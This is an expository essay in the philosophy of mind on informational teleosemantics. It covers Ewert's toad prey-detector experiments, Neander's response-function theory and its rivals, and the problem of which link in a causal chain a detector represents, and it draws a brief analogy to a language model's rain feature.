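# Informational teleosemantics and how far along the causal chain a detector's function reaches

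## Functions, detectors and the chain of causes behind a signal

Informational teleosemantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind about what gives an inner state its meaning. It holds that a state represents what the mechanism producing it has the function of responding to. For example, a nerve cell in a toad's brain fires when a worm crawls past. On this theory, the firing represents a worm, or something close to a worm, because natural selection preserved the machinery that made such cells fire at worms. The theory is one of several teleosemantic theories, which all make meaning depend on the functions of the systems that produce or use a representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes Fred Dretske's work of the 1980s as an early form of the informational branch and Karen Neander's theory as a recent one. Ruth Millikan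 and David Papineau developed the branch that explains meaning primarily by how an organism uses its representations.

Informational teleosemantics is attractive partly because functions seem a safe place to start. Biologists attribute them to hearts and glands without supposing that these organs have thoughts, so a theory that explains meaning in terms of functions does not assume what it sets out to explain. The theory runs into trouble because detectors respond to distant things only by responding to nearer ones. A toad's brain responds to a worm only through nerve signals, which come from an image on the retina, which comes from light.

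### Two chains

A language model that processes text about the weather stands at the end of a similar chain.

| | A toad and a worm | A language model and the rain |
|---|---|---|
| Far end | A worm crawls past | Rain falls on a town |
| | Light bounces off the worm | A resident writes about the rain |
| | An image forms on the retina | The writing becomes a digital text |
| Near end | Signals travel up the optic nerve | The text reaches the model as tokens |
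| Inner state | A cell in the midbrain fires | A feature becomes active |
| Result | The toad snaps | The model predicts the word "umbrella" |

In the right-hand column, tokens are the words and pieces of words that software cuts a text into before a language model processes it. For each token, the model computes large arrays of numbers called activations. A feature is a direction or unit in those activations that responds to a recognisable kind of input, such as passages about rain, and affects the output. The output layer, the last part of the model, turns the activations into a probability for every possible next token.

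Next-token prediction means training a model to give a high probability to the word or word-piece that comes next in a text. Developers first do this with very large amounts of text, in a stage called pre-training. In later stages, called fine-tuning, they adjust the same model with chosen examples or with rewards for good answers.

The inner state could be about any of several causes in the chain behind it. For the toad's cell, the candidates include the worm, the light and the retinal image. For the feature, they include the rain, somebody's report of rain, and a certain pattern of tokens. The rain case is messier because a writer with their own beliefs and purposes comes between the rain and the text, so text about rain can turn up when no rain fell, as in a novel, a lie or a mistaken forecast. The rain may also have stopped years before the text reaches the model.

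A researcher who looks at the passages that activate the feature and labels it "rain" may have made a good guess, but labelling the feature does not make the guess true. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains why interpretation cannot be the general source of meaning. If a state gets its meaning from someone's thoughts about it, those thoughts need a meaning too, and if further thoughts have to supply it, the explanation never ends. Some states must therefore have a meaning in their own right.

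### Content, error and the crude causal theory

The content of a state is what it represents, and so what must be the case for the state to be correct. In Papineau's example, the belief that Elvis Presley once visited Paris is true if and only if he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two jobs for a theory of content, explaining why a state represents anything at all and explaining why it represents one thing rather than another. Explaining which link in a causal chain a state represents is part of the second job.

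The choice matters because it determines what counts as a mistake. Suppose a toad snaps at a moving strip of cardboard. If the firing of its cell means that a worm is there, the toad has misrepresented its surroundings. If the firing means only that a worm-shaped image is on the retina, the toad has made no mistake. Similarly, a rain feature that becomes active on a page of fiction is in error if its content is that it rained, but correct if its content is that the text mentions rain. Many philosophers think that nothing can represent unless it can also misrepresent, so a theory that leaves no room for error faces a serious objection.

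The simplest causal theory leaves no room for error. Jerry Fodor named it the crude causal theory, and nobody now defends it, but it shows what a better theory has to do. In the encyclopedia's version, a state R represents that an F is present if and only if every R is caused by the presence of an F. Suppose that cats usually cause Joan's belief that there is a cat, but one evening a small fox causes it. We would naturally say that Joan has made a mistake. On the crude theory, however, she hasn't, because small foxes are now among the belief's causes and so it must mean that there is a cat or a small fox. Any other apparent error would widen the content in the same way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". In *Covariance II*, Cummins notes a further defect: not all cats cause the symbol for a cat.

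The crude theory also fails to determine which cause in the chain a thought is about. Cows cause thoughts of cows, and so do cow-shaped images on the retina. Garson points out in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that the theory gives no reason why such a thought should be about the cow rather than the image, or why it should not be about both.

Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, tested whether a theory could determine a state's content using only the candidate causes and their probabilities. Their example is a belief-state that both dogs and distant foxes set off. One theory identifies the state's content with the proposition X for which Pr(X | B) is highest, where B is the occurrence of the state. This theory cannot account for error, because "a dog or a distant fox" is more probable than "a dog" whenever foxes sometimes trigger the state.

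Another theory reverses the conditional probability and picks the X for which Pr(B | X) is highest. This can handle the fox case. Suppose, with invented figures, that dogs trigger the state 90 per cent of the time and distant foxes 30 per cent, and that the two are equally common and never appear together. Then "a dog or a distant fox" triggers it 60 per cent of the time, so the theory picks "a dog". But the retinal pattern has at least as high a probability of triggering the state as the dog does, and normally a higher one. Dogs trigger the state only by way of a retinal pattern, and once the pattern is there, it makes no further difference whether a dog produced it. Pr(B | dog) is therefore an average of the probability of the state with the pattern and its lower probability without it, weighted by how often dogs produce the pattern. That average cannot exceed the probability with the pattern.

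Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories of this kind and 240 hybrids. Some could allow for error and others could pick out the right link in the causal chain, but none could do both. Their result does not cover theories that add something else to the probabilities.

Frequencies seem to be the wrong basis for content. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián give the example of the drone fly, a harmless insect that mimics the honeybee. If drone flies and honeybees each trigger a certain brain state in a predator with a probability of 0.6, and drone flies are more common than honeybees, then drone flies cause most occurrences of the state. Yet the predator leaves the insect alone, which is hard to explain unless the state means a bee or something dangerous. Artiga and Sebastián also remark that if frequencies fixed content, killing some bees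 could change what an animal's mental state is about.

### What a function adds

Teleosemantics adds an appeal to history. A trait's selected-effects function is what earlier instances of the trait did that helps to explain why selection favoured it. Neander's 1991 definition, which the encyclopedia reproduces, covers the parts of organisms. It says that a part's function is to do whatever parts of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in leaving descendants and helping relatives to leave them) and so caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the part. For example, hearts both pump blood and make a thumping sound, but their function is to pump because only the pumping helped ancestors survive.

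Something can have a function in this sense without being able to perform it. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because the function depends on the gland's history, which the damage does not change. Success does not have to be common either. Papineau observes that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, even though fertilising eggs is their function.

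He makes the same point with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which have one call for leopards, one for eagles and one for snakes. Imagine that the monkeys are so jumpy that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of their eagle calls. Selection might well produce such monkeys, because a needless glance at the sky does little harm and a missed eagle can be fatal. But the call only helped the monkeys when there was an eagle, and those occasions explain why vervets still have it. A call that follows a cloud is therefore a false alarm about an eagle, however common such calls are. The statistical theories could not yield this result for the bee and the drone fly.

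When teleosemantic theorists say what a gland or a signal is "supposed" to do, they are applying a standard that comes from facts about the past, and no conclusion about what ought to happen follows from it. This history need not be genetic. Papineau has appealed to learning, Dretske to conditioning, and Garson has argued that a process can count as selection if it retains some items and not others, even without copying any of them. Whether training a neural network qualifies is a similar question.

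Selection history also has to be interpreted with care, because different traits can occur together. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a child's toy, a closed container holding balls of several sizes and divided by layers whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When the toy is shaken, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level. All the smallest balls are green, and none of the others are, but the small balls would fall just as well if they were red. There was therefore selection of green balls, since they ended up at the bottom, but selection for smallness, since size explains why they got through.

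The distinction rules out properties that merely accompany the causally relevant ones. Suppose every worm in a toad's habitat is brown, but the toad's visual system would respond the same way to a worm of any colour. Then the worms' colour did not contribute to the toad's past success, so there was no selection for responding to brown.

It does not, however, rule out the retinal image. The green paint plays no part in getting a ball through a hole, whereas every link between worm and nerve cell helps the toad get food. Dretske saw the difficulty in 1986. If selection favoured a state for indicating something distant, it also favoured the state for indicating the nearer thing, because the state indicates the distant thing by indicating the nearer one. The same problem arises with later effects. The encyclopedia cites a case of Neander's in which a changed haemoglobin lets antelopes take up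 more oxygen, which lets them climb to higher ground, where they find richer pasture and grow healthier. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. An appeal to selected effects can therefore allow for error and still leave several links of the chain as candidates.

Teleosemantic theories differ over which function determines a representation's content. On a producer-based theory, it is the function of the mechanism that makes the representation, so content depends on what should cause the representation. Neander's theory is of this type. She speaks of response functions, which are functions to produce a certain state in response to a certain kind of cause.

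On a consumer-based theory, a representation's content depends on the mechanism that uses it, and so on what must be true for that use to succeed as it did in the past. Millikan's theory is the best-known example. Papineau takes the same approach to vervets, determining the meaning of a call from the behaviour of the monkeys that hear it.

### Which link, and which property

Two disagreements are often conflated here. The distality problem concerns which link of the causal chain a state represents, such as the worm, the light or the image on the retina. The property problem concerns which of several properties found together at one link the state represents. Garson separates them by asking what the parties already agree on. Those who argue about whether the toad's cell means "worm", "edible snack" or "small elongated object moving along its longest axis" agree that the cell is about the thing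 on the ground, but disagree about how the cell represents it. Someone who thinks the cell is about the retina disagrees with them about which thing the cell represents.

The rain feature raises both the distality problem and the property problem. The distality problem is whether the feature is about the weather, the writer's report or the tokens. Even if everyone agrees that it is about the weather, the property problem remains, because the feature could stand for rain, for wet weather in general, or for the sort of day on which people carry umbrellas. The property problem also arises for the tokens, since the feature might track one word or many words related to dampness.

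A theory can solve one of these problems without solving the other. Sober's distinction helps to choose between properties at the same link in the causal chain, at least when only one of them makes a causal difference. It does not solve the distality problem, which seems to need some solution because people plainly do represent distant things. Someone who sees a chair across the room walks over and sits on it, which would make little sense if they represented only the light coming from it. Roche and Sober add that a theory must do more than place content outside the mind, since a theory on which beliefs concern only the believer's retinas does that but still confines content to the body.

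According to Martinez's review of her book *A Mark of the Mental*, Neander distinguishes six ways in which a rival candidate can compete with the desired content, several of which involve properties that occur together, and she discusses distality last.

Garson calls the distality problem "horizontal" and the property problem "vertical". These labels fit a diagram in which the causal chain runs across the page from worm to brain. If the chain runs down the page instead, the question of how far back a state reaches becomes the vertical one, so readers cannot tell which problem each label refers to until an author explains it. The names "distality problem" and "property problem" are clearer because they do not depend on how anyone draws the diagram.

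## The toad's prey detector: which property of the worm it responds to

Philosophers often discuss the toad because biologists know in unusual detail what makes its brain respond to prey. Much of that knowledge comes from Jörg-Peter Ewert, who began working on toads in the early 1960s. He is a neuroethologist, a biologist who studies the nervous mechanisms behind animals' natural behaviour. His results bear on the property problem because they show which features of a worm the toad responds to.

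### Ewert's moving strips

In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert describes an experiment in which a flat black object circled a toad at constant speed against a white background. The experimenters counted how often the toad turned towards the object in a set time, such as one minute, and varied the object's dimensions from a few millimetres to a few centimetres. Lengthening it in the direction of movement made the toad turn more often, up to a limit, while lengthening it across that direction made the toad turn less often. With squares, both dimensions grew together, so small squares attracted toads and large ones made them back away.

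In the clearest comparison, a toad hunts a strip of cardboard moving along its long axis but not the same strip moving at right angles to that axis. Ewert's laboratory calls these the "worm" and "anti-worm" configurations. The strip's colour, area and outline are the same in both, so they cannot explain the difference. Direction of travel cannot explain it either, because a horizontal strip counts as an anti-worm when it moves vertically. Toads therefore respond to a relation between an object's shape and its movement.

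Ewert defines the stimulus as the whole category of potential prey that are narrow across the direction in which they crawl, which includes beetles, woodlice and millipedes as well as worms. Tadpoles, which eat plants, lack the preference for this shape. Young toads have it after metamorphosis without ever having caught anything, which suggests that it comes from natural selection rather than learning. Learning can still alter it, since toads that became used to feeding from an experimenter's hand grew less selective.

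### The T5(2) cells

A toad's retina has several types of ganglion cell, the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. None of them shows the toad's preference for the worm configuration. The preference appears further along, in the optic tectum, a midbrain region containing a map of the visual field. Ewert and his colleagues found a type of cell there, labelled T5(2) or T5.2, whose firing varies with the shape of the strip much as the toad's behaviour does. Each cell responds to stimuli in an area of the visual field about 25 degrees across.

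*Seeing Past Causes* (Collier 2018) summarises the wiring behind this preference. Other cells in the tectum excite T5(2) cells, and cells in the neighbouring pretectal thalamus inhibit them. The inhibiting cells respond to large objects and to extension across the direction of movement. A strip moving lengthwise therefore produces plenty of excitation and little inhibition, while a strip moving sideways produces enough inhibition to keep the T5(2) cells almost silent.

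Ewert's group recorded from these cells in toads that were free to move. In one recording, the strip measured 2.5 by 20 millimetres. When it moved like a worm, the cell's firing rate climbed steeply, and the toad turned towards the strip shortly after the peak. When it moved like an anti-worm, the cell fired only weakly and the toad stayed still. When a toad was inattentive, its cells responded weakly even to the worm configuration, though still more strongly than to the anti-worm, and the toad did not try to catch the strip.

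These recordings show that the cells' firing is correlated with the behaviour, but not that it causes the behaviour. When Ewert and his colleagues passed a current through the layer of the tectum that contains the cells, toads turned or snapped as if prey were present, aiming at the place corresponding to the electrode's position on the map. This is good evidence that activity in that layer can trigger prey-catching, but the current also excites neighbouring cells, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the T5(2) cells.

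In the other experiment, the researchers recorded from a T5(2) cell with one electrode and destroyed tissue in the pretectal thalamus, the source of the inhibition, with a second. The cell then fired strongly in response to a strip moving sideways, and the toad turned to catch it. Toads with this damage treated every moving object as prey and stopped fleeing from threats. The cell and the animal lost the same discrimination at the same time, as we should expect if the animal's choice depends on cells of this kind. That choice probably depends on a small population of them working with other types of cell, so "the toad's prey detector" is a simplification.

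### Neander's response functions

Neander accepts that the firing of T5(2) cells represents something, and asks what it represents. She builds her answer on the selected-effects account of functions, but adds that a system responds to an event, in her sense, only if the event causes the response. She also holds that an event causes its effects in virtue of some of its properties and not others. For example, the balls in Sober's toy fell through the holes because they were small, not because they were green.

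Neander's resulting theory, which Collier quotes from *A Mark of the Mental*, is that a sensory or perceptual state R has the content "there's C" if and only if the system that produces R has the function of producing R-type events in response to C-type events, in virtue of their being C. She restricts the theory to perceptual states that do not involve concepts, so someone who has the concept of a toad but cannot tell toads from frogs is not a counterexample.

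One way to find out which property an object acted through is to ask whether the cell would still have fired if the object had lacked that property but otherwise stayed as similar as possible. This wording is Collier's. Neander is neutral between this counterfactual test and an interventionist test of whether some possible manipulation of the property would change the firing. The two tests give the same results here. Ewert's experiments were manipulations of this sort, so we mostly don't have to guess what the cell would have done.

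| Object | Is it food? | Is it small and elongated, and moving along its long axis? | Does the cell fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crawling earthworm | Yes | Yes | Strongly |
| A cardboard strip moving lengthwise | No | Yes | Strongly |
| A cardboard strip moving sideways | No | No | Hardly at all |
| An earthworm dragged sideways | Yes | No | Hardly at all, judging by the strips |

The cell fires as much for an inedible strip moving lengthwise as it does for a crawling earthworm. It barely fires for an earthworm dragged sideways, even though that earthworm is still food. So the earthworm makes the cell fire in virtue of its configuration, and its being food is causally irrelevant to the firing.

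This result identifies what causes the cells to fire, but the theory concerns their function. An electrode can also make a T5(2) cell fire, but nobody thinks that toads have these cells in order to detect electrodes. The history of selection connects the cause to the function. Among the toad's ancestors, small crawling animals made such cells fire because of their configuration, the firing led to meals, and selection preserved the machinery because of those meals. The machinery therefore has the function of firing in response to that configuration.

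A response function requires a property that caused the response. The object's configuration caused the cell to fire. Its food value never did, although it explains why swallowing the object helped the toad. On Neander's theory, a firing T5(2) cell therefore means roughly that something small and elongated is moving along its long axis, which philosophers often shorten to "wormy".

On Neander's account, a toad that snaps at a cardboard strip makes no perceptual mistake, because the strip really is small, elongated and moving along its long axis. Misrepresentation occurs when an electrode sets off the cell with nothing there, or when a toad with a damaged thalamus responds to a strip moving sideways. Many people will find the verdict on the cardboard odd, because the toad seems to have made an obvious error. Neander can reply that the toad perceived the strip accurately but failed to catch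 food. The toad needed food, but it does not follow that any state of its visual system was about food.

"Wormy" is also harder to define than it sounds. Collier, drawing on Ewert's later work, reports that the cells fire best at rectangles moving along their longest axis and at moving squares whose sides are no more than 43 per cent of the width of the toad's snout. This description makes the content a disjunction of two shapes. Ewert's own description avoids the disjunction, since he thinks the toad's visual system relates an object's length to its width by a single rule that both shapes satisfy. A harder problem is that the firing rate changes gradually with shape, while a content has to be either true or false of a given object. The theory therefore needs a cut-off, and the history of selection may not determine a sharp one.

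### Properties that no experiment can separate

The test works well when something can have one property without the other. The brownness of worms is the easy case. Fodor thought that selection could not help even here, because an animal that eats worms in a habitat where they are all brown also eats brown things, and natural selection does not depend on "what description you eat them under". Sober's distinction between selection of a property and selection for it answers this objection.

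Some pairs of properties necessarily belong to exactly the same things. Anything wormy is also wormy-or-a-four-sided-triangle, and vice versa, because a four-sided triangle is impossible. Neander answers that the disjunctive property causes nothing, which is plausible but depends on a general view about which properties are causes. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga holds that distinguishing natural properties from such artificial ones is a problem for all of philosophy, and that it would be unfair to reject a theory of content for not having solved it.

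Another rival, "moving object", is too general. Everything wormy moves, but selection would not have favoured a toad that hunted anything that moved, including predators. The rival "wormy object on Earth" is too specific, even though all the relevant worms have been on Earth. Collier imagines moving the ancestral toads to a copy of their habitat on Mars. Selection would have favoured the same circuit there, so the worms' location contributed nothing to its selection.

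### Prey as a rival answer

The hardest candidate for Neander is "prey", or "food", which, unlike brownness or four-sided triangles, figures in serious biology. Ewert says the T5(2) cells are better described as prey-detectors than as worm-detectors, because they also respond to things that are not wormlike and because their output measures how well an object fits the category that triggers hunting. But that category is itself defined by shape and movement, so his remark does not clearly favour "food" over "wormy". Millikan arrives at "frog food" in the similar case of the frog by looking at the mechanisms that use the signal.

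The case for "prey" as the content of the toad's representation is that it would explain why the toad snaps. The philosopher Carolyn Price holds that representations should explain behaviour, and that their content should be the condition that makes the behaviour appropriate. If a friend glances at a barometer and picks up an umbrella, you infer that she thinks it will rain, because that thought makes taking an umbrella sensible. The thought that the needle has moved would not do so on its own. Similarly, snapping is appropriate when there is prey, but not merely because something has a certain shape.

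Neander replies that the science of vision has a different task, which is to explain how the visual system turns light on the retina into the firing of a T5(2) cell, and that "prey" is the wrong description for that purpose. The red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* tastes bad to toads and is not their prey, yet it has the right configuration and makes the cells fire. Describing the stimulus as "wormy" explains both this response and why toads ignore prey that moves in the wrong way.

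She can also explain the behaviour, in two parts. The toad snaps because its visual system has registered a wormy object, and that state drives the snapping muscles. The state is connected to those muscles because wormy objects were usually edible in the habitats of the toad's ancestors. Prey is then part of the explanation as a fact about the environment, not as what the cell represents. Paul Pietroski and Peter Schulte have also argued that contents of the "wormy" kind are the ones that explain behaviour. The drawback is that the toad's representation no longer shows why its behaviour makes sense, as the belief about rain does for the woman with the umbrella. Whether this is a serious loss depends on how closely an explanation of a toad's behaviour should resemble an explanation of a person's.

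A third group of answers uses a disjunction, such as "worm or beetle or woodlouse". This covers the different animals that have actually fed toads, and its supporters can say that the toad is about to catch a beetle, not a shape. But a cell that fires equally at all three gives no sign of distinguishing them, and each animal fails Neander's causal test because a cardboard strip of the same size would have caused the same firing.

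### The probabilistic version: wormy and prey

Collier keeps the idea that content depends on a function of carrying information, but replaces causes with probabilities. A state carries information about prey if

Pr(prey | the cell fires) ≠ Pr(prey).

Suppose, for illustration, that prey is in front of a toad 5 per cent of the time, but 60 per cent of the time when its T5(2) cells are firing. The firing then carries information about prey, even though the cells respond to shape. Similarly, a barometer carries information about storms even though storms do not push its needle. Falling air pressure produces both the storm and the needle's movement.

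The inequality is very easy to satisfy, so selection must largely determine what a state represents. On Collier's theory, a state has the content "there's C" if and only if the system that produces it has the function of producing it in a way that makes it covary with C, that is, tend to occur together with C. Selection need not have favoured the most informative detector, because a more accurate circuit may have drawbacks for the toad that outweigh the extra meals. Collier argues that selection favours the variant whose firing coincides with prey just often enough. This also separates his theory from Dretske's 1988 suggestion that a state represents whatever is most probable given its occurrence. Neander objected that a wormy thing somewhere in a wide region is always at least as probable as a wormy thing at one spot, so Dretske's rule would make the toad's representation of location less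 precise than its aim.

Ancestral toads benefited both when the cells fired at prey and when they fired at something wormy, so Collier concludes that the cells have two contents. Neander would regard this as a failure to decide between them, but Collier considers it an advantage and appeals to the vision scientist David Marr's levels of explanation. "Wormy" belongs to the account of how the circuit processes its input, and "prey" to the account of what problem the circuit solves for the toad.

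Collier argues that the two contents are distinct and cannot be merged into one, "wormy or prey". In Collier's example, all and only the prey animals in a habitat are brown. One kind of toad detects prey by its configuration and another by its colour. Both catch the same number, so covarying with prey contributes equally to their fitness. But if the colour circuit takes more resources to build and maintain, the toads that use configuration will outcompete the others. Detecting prey and detecting it by configuration therefore contribute separately to success, and Collier infers that there are two functions.

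When a toad sees a strip of cardboard, it is hard to say whether it has made a mistake, because its state is correct as a representation of something wormy and incorrect as a representation of prey. Collier could accept this, and he compares it to saying "some of the guests came", which may be strictly true while suggesting something false. The comparison is not fully reassuring, because listeners have reasons for attributing both messages to a speaker. Nothing comparable in the toad requires a second message if the two-part explanation of its behaviour is good enough.

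Human colour vision is another difficulty for Collier's theory. On one hypothesis, primates evolved the ability to see red because it helped them find ripe fruit. The theory then seems to imply that seeing red represents ripe fruit as well as redness, which Collier admits is hard to believe. He replies that the toad's T5(2) cells lead almost directly to hunting movements, whereas human red-detectors feed into many activities and may have lost any function connected with fruit. That may be true, but his definition of content does not mention how closely a state is tied to action. If selection for finding fruit had never stopped, seeing red would still represent ripe fruit under his definition.

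### Artiga's proposal

Artiga also wants to take the biological importance of prey into account, but he looks for a single content. He rejects the idea that a state represents all the candidates at once, arguing that this removes the indeterminacy only by assigning contents that no one, including scientists, would accept.

Artiga begins, as Millikan does, with the mechanism that uses the signal, and lists the properties of the object that help to explain the mechanism's past success. Dragonflies, for example, hunt mosquitoes using specialised nerve cells that stay silent until a small target moves in the right direction, and they catch their prey on about 95 per cent of attempts. The list for a dragonfly hunting mosquitoes includes being a mosquito, being small, being nutritious and being able to fly. Artiga then asks which of these properties best explains why the others occur together.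 Being a mosquito explains why the object is small, nutritious and winged, whereas being small does not explain why it is nutritious, nor does being nutritious explain why it has wings. On this account, the cells therefore represent a mosquito.

More formally, let P be the set of candidate properties, and let T contain every ordered pair from P in which the first property helps to explain the second. Other things being equal, the property that appears most often in first place in T has the widest explanatory scope and is the content. Only objective relations count, such as the biological mechanisms by which mosquitoes develop wings, so the choice does not depend on what an observer finds illuminating.

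Dragonflies eat mosquitoes, aphids, leafhoppers and other insects. Artiga at first assumes that they eat only mosquitoes, but he accepts that with the full diet the content becomes a disjunction of these insects, roughly equivalent to "bug". For an animal with a toad's diet, the same reasoning would presumably give "worm or beetle or woodlouse", and so on. It might be possible to replace this list with a single property. Crawling animals mostly travel head first, so being a small crawling animal helps to explain both why a thing moves along its long axis and why it is nutritious. That would bring Artiga's answer close to "prey", and unlike Neander he could say that a toad misrepresents a strip of cardboard when it snaps at one. Artiga does explain such snapping by saying that the toad falsely represents a fly.

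Artiga's theory and Neander's can therefore agree about all of Ewert's measurements and disagree about what the cells mean. They differ over whether content depends on the properties that trigger a state or the properties that explain why acting on it succeeded. One point in Neander's favour is that Artiga's answer changes with the toad's diet. If a new kind of beetle became a regular part of that diet, it would be added to the disjunction, even though the visual system worked exactly as before. Artiga can reply that a change in what makes an animal's behaviour succeed should change its contents, even if its visual system stays the same.

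### Does neuroscience need normal functions?

Neander defends her preference for "wormy" by appealing to scientific practice rather than intuition. She argues that the sciences of the brain already use the ingredients of her theory. Physiologists rely on a notion of normal function whenever they say that an organ is malfunctioning. She holds that cognitive scientists apply the same notion to perception and thought, and also treat both as information processing. If so, they are already committed to states that are about things and can be wrong, where information provides the aboutness and normal functions provide the standard of correctness. This would give informational teleosemantics scientific support.

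Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, thinks Neander has won the argument about the toad against other teleosemantic theorists, but denies that normal functions explain anything in cognitive science. In her view, a computational theorist explains an ability by showing that a system computes some mathematical function, and that computing it leads to success in the system's usual surroundings. Marr explained edge detection this way, by a calculation on light intensity across the retina.

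Egan argues that such theories have their own standard of correctness. Suppose a scheme interprets the physical states of an adding device as numbers. If the device goes from the states for 57 and 43 to the state for 100, it has added correctly. If it goes to the state for 99, it has made a mistake, and if it ends in a state to which the scheme assigns no number, it has malfunctioned. All of this follows from the scheme and the rules of addition, regardless of the device's history.

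Egan says the toad researchers had to identify the cells that mediate prey recognition and establish precisely what makes them fire. Doing both explained the toad's ability to recognise prey. Only then could anyone say what selection had favoured the cells for, so Egan concludes that Neander has "the order of explanation backwards". Egan considers talk of what the cells represent a convenient gloss on their causal role.

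The order in which researchers find things out need not be the order of explanation. People discovered that hearts pump blood before they could say that pumping is the heart's function, but selection for pumping may still explain why there are hearts. Likewise, selection for responding to wormy objects may explain why toads have T5(2) cells with the sensitivities that Ewert measured.

A stronger reply starts from the surgically damaged toads. Before the operation, the cell ignores a strip moving sideways, and afterwards it fires in response to one. Both causal profiles are equally real, yet Ewert describes the operation as abolishing prey detection, not as giving the toad a new movement detector. Justifying that description requires a standard by which the intact profile is the right one, and Neander's account of functions supplies it.

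Egan answers that the researchers' choice of what to explain already provides the standard, without any reference to ancestors. They set out to explain how an intact toad recognises prey, and the damaged toad can no longer do so. This seems right as an account of laboratory practice. Ewert began by treating the toad's brain as a black box and measuring how its responses varied with the stimulus. He could have drawn the same curves and traced the same circuit even if he had believed that toads had no evolutionary history.

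Egan's answer makes the standard depend on the interests of researchers. She accepts this because she thinks content is a gloss, but it does not help a theorist who wants the toad's states to have a meaning independently of anyone who studies them. Neander can therefore keep her functions as an account of what makes a state correct or incorrect, even if neuroscientists manage without them. But she then loses some of her case against "prey", which relied on the claim that "wormy" is the content vision scientists need. If a purely causal description of the circuit serves them equally well, Ewert's experiments establish what makes the cell fire, and a philosophical argument is needed to get from there to what the cell represents.

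## The worm or its retinal image: Neander's rule for distal content

Neander's theory implies that a firing T5(2) cell represents something wormy, not something edible or brown. All three descriptions are of the worm, but a worm-shaped image on the toad's retina also makes the cell fire. The theory as described so far doesn't explain why the firing should represent the worm and not the image.

### Two response functions

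Neander accepts that her theory needs something beyond response functions to determine content. Balthazar quotes her reasoning in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*. A visual system responds to the visible features of distant objects by responding to patterns of light on the retina, and if selection favoured a system for "doing one thing by doing another", Neander says, it favoured the system for doing both. The toad's visual system therefore has the function of making T5(2) cells fire in response to wormy objects and the function of making them fire in response to wormy images. If response functions alone determine content, the firing represents both the object and the image.

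The causal test that excluded food does not exclude the image, because it only chooses between properties of a single event. The worm's crawling and the forming of the image are two events, and each contributed to the firing through its own shape and movement. If we instead chose the event that the firing depends on more closely, we would choose the image, because an artificial image on the retina would set off the cell without a worm, whereas a worm in complete darkness would not. By the same reasoning, we would choose the optic nerve signals over the image, and we would end at whichever cells connect directly to the T5(2) cell.

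In reply to the 2013 chapter in which Neander set out her theory of response functions, Millikan argues that selection favoured mechanisms for producing true representations, not for producing them in a particular way. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) summarise her example in the *Introduction* to *Millikan and Her Critics*. Someone concludes from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Dan Dennett is in the next room, and by luck he is. Whatever uses this belief works as well as it would have if the evidence had been good.

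Ancestral toads caught worms because they had inherited cells sensitive to certain retinal images, so Neander seems right to count responding to those images among the cells' functions. A toad would also have got its meal if a cell had fired by fluke just as a worm crawled past, but such flukes were surely too rare to explain why toads have these cells.

### The rule, link by link

Neander's solution is to add a rule that chooses between the functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as two conditions. Let C be a candidate for what a state represents, and let P be a cause that lies between C and the state. The state represents C and not P if:

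1. selection favoured the system for producing the state in response to C; and
2. where selection also favoured the system for producing the state in response to P, it did so because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

Garson states the rule in terms of information. If P carries information about C, but C does not carry information about P, the state represents C.

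We can apply the rule to the toad by starting next to the T5(2) cell and working outwards. The signals in the optic nerve carry information about the retinal image, because the image caused them, but the image carries no information about the signals it causes, so under the rule the image replaces the signals. The image carries information about the light that formed it, so the light replaces the image. The light carries information about the wormy object that reflected it, so the object replaces the light.

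The means-end version gives the same answer. Responding to certain patterns of light was useful to toads because it was how they responded to small crawling animals, and not the other way around.

Suppose an experimenter stimulates a toad's retina with a worm-shaped pattern when nothing is in front of the animal. If the two response functions alone determined content, the firing would represent both the object and the image, so the toad would be wrong about the object but right about the image. Under Neander's rule, the firing represents only the object, so the toad is wrong.

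According to the encyclopedia, Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga have questioned whether the rule is consistent with Neander's basic idea that content follows response functions. The two are at least in tension, because Neander accepts that the toad's visual system has a function of responding to images but denies that the state represents them. To avoid a contradiction, she has to treat the response function as necessary but not sufficient for content. Schulte rejects the rule but argues that it is consistent with the rest of the theory.

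### Why information has to be causal

The rule works only if information runs in one direction, and whether it does depends on how we define information. On Neander's definition, an effect carries information about its cause. The worm causes the image, but the image does not cause the worm, so the image carries information about the worm and not the reverse.

On a purely probabilistic definition like Collier's, the asymmetry disappears. The image carries information about the worm if

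Pr(worm | image) ≠ Pr(worm).

Provided that neither the worm nor the image has a probability of zero, this holds exactly when

Pr(image | worm) ≠ Pr(image).

Both inequalities mean that the probability of the worm and the image occurring together differs from the product of their separate probabilities. Therefore, if the image carries probabilistic information about the worm, the worm also carries probabilistic information about the image, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

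Comparing the strengths of the correlations would break the tie, but usually in favour of the nearer cause, as with the dog and the retinal pattern in Roche and Sober's example. Artiga and Sebastián discuss nerve cells in the fusiform face area, a part of the human brain that responds to faces. The activity of these cells normally depends more strongly on activity in the thalamus, an earlier stage of visual processing, than on whether a face is present. If cells represented whatever their activity statistically depends on most, these cells would represent activity elsewhere in the brain rather than faces.

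The causal definition has its own problem. The encyclopedia reports Ganson's objection that vision sometimes judges an object's distance from cues that are statistically related to the distance but not caused by it. Neander's theory does not easily explain how the resulting states could represent distance. She cannot easily switch to a statistical definition for these cases, because her rule would then lose its asymmetry.

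### Causes beyond the worm

If the rule replaces each cause with an earlier one, it is not obvious why it should stop at the worm. Heavy rain can bring earthworms to the surface, and when it does, the rain is a cause of the worm being there, and so of the image and the firing. The image then carries information about the rain as well as the worm. If the rule went back as far as the rain, the firing would mean that it has rained.

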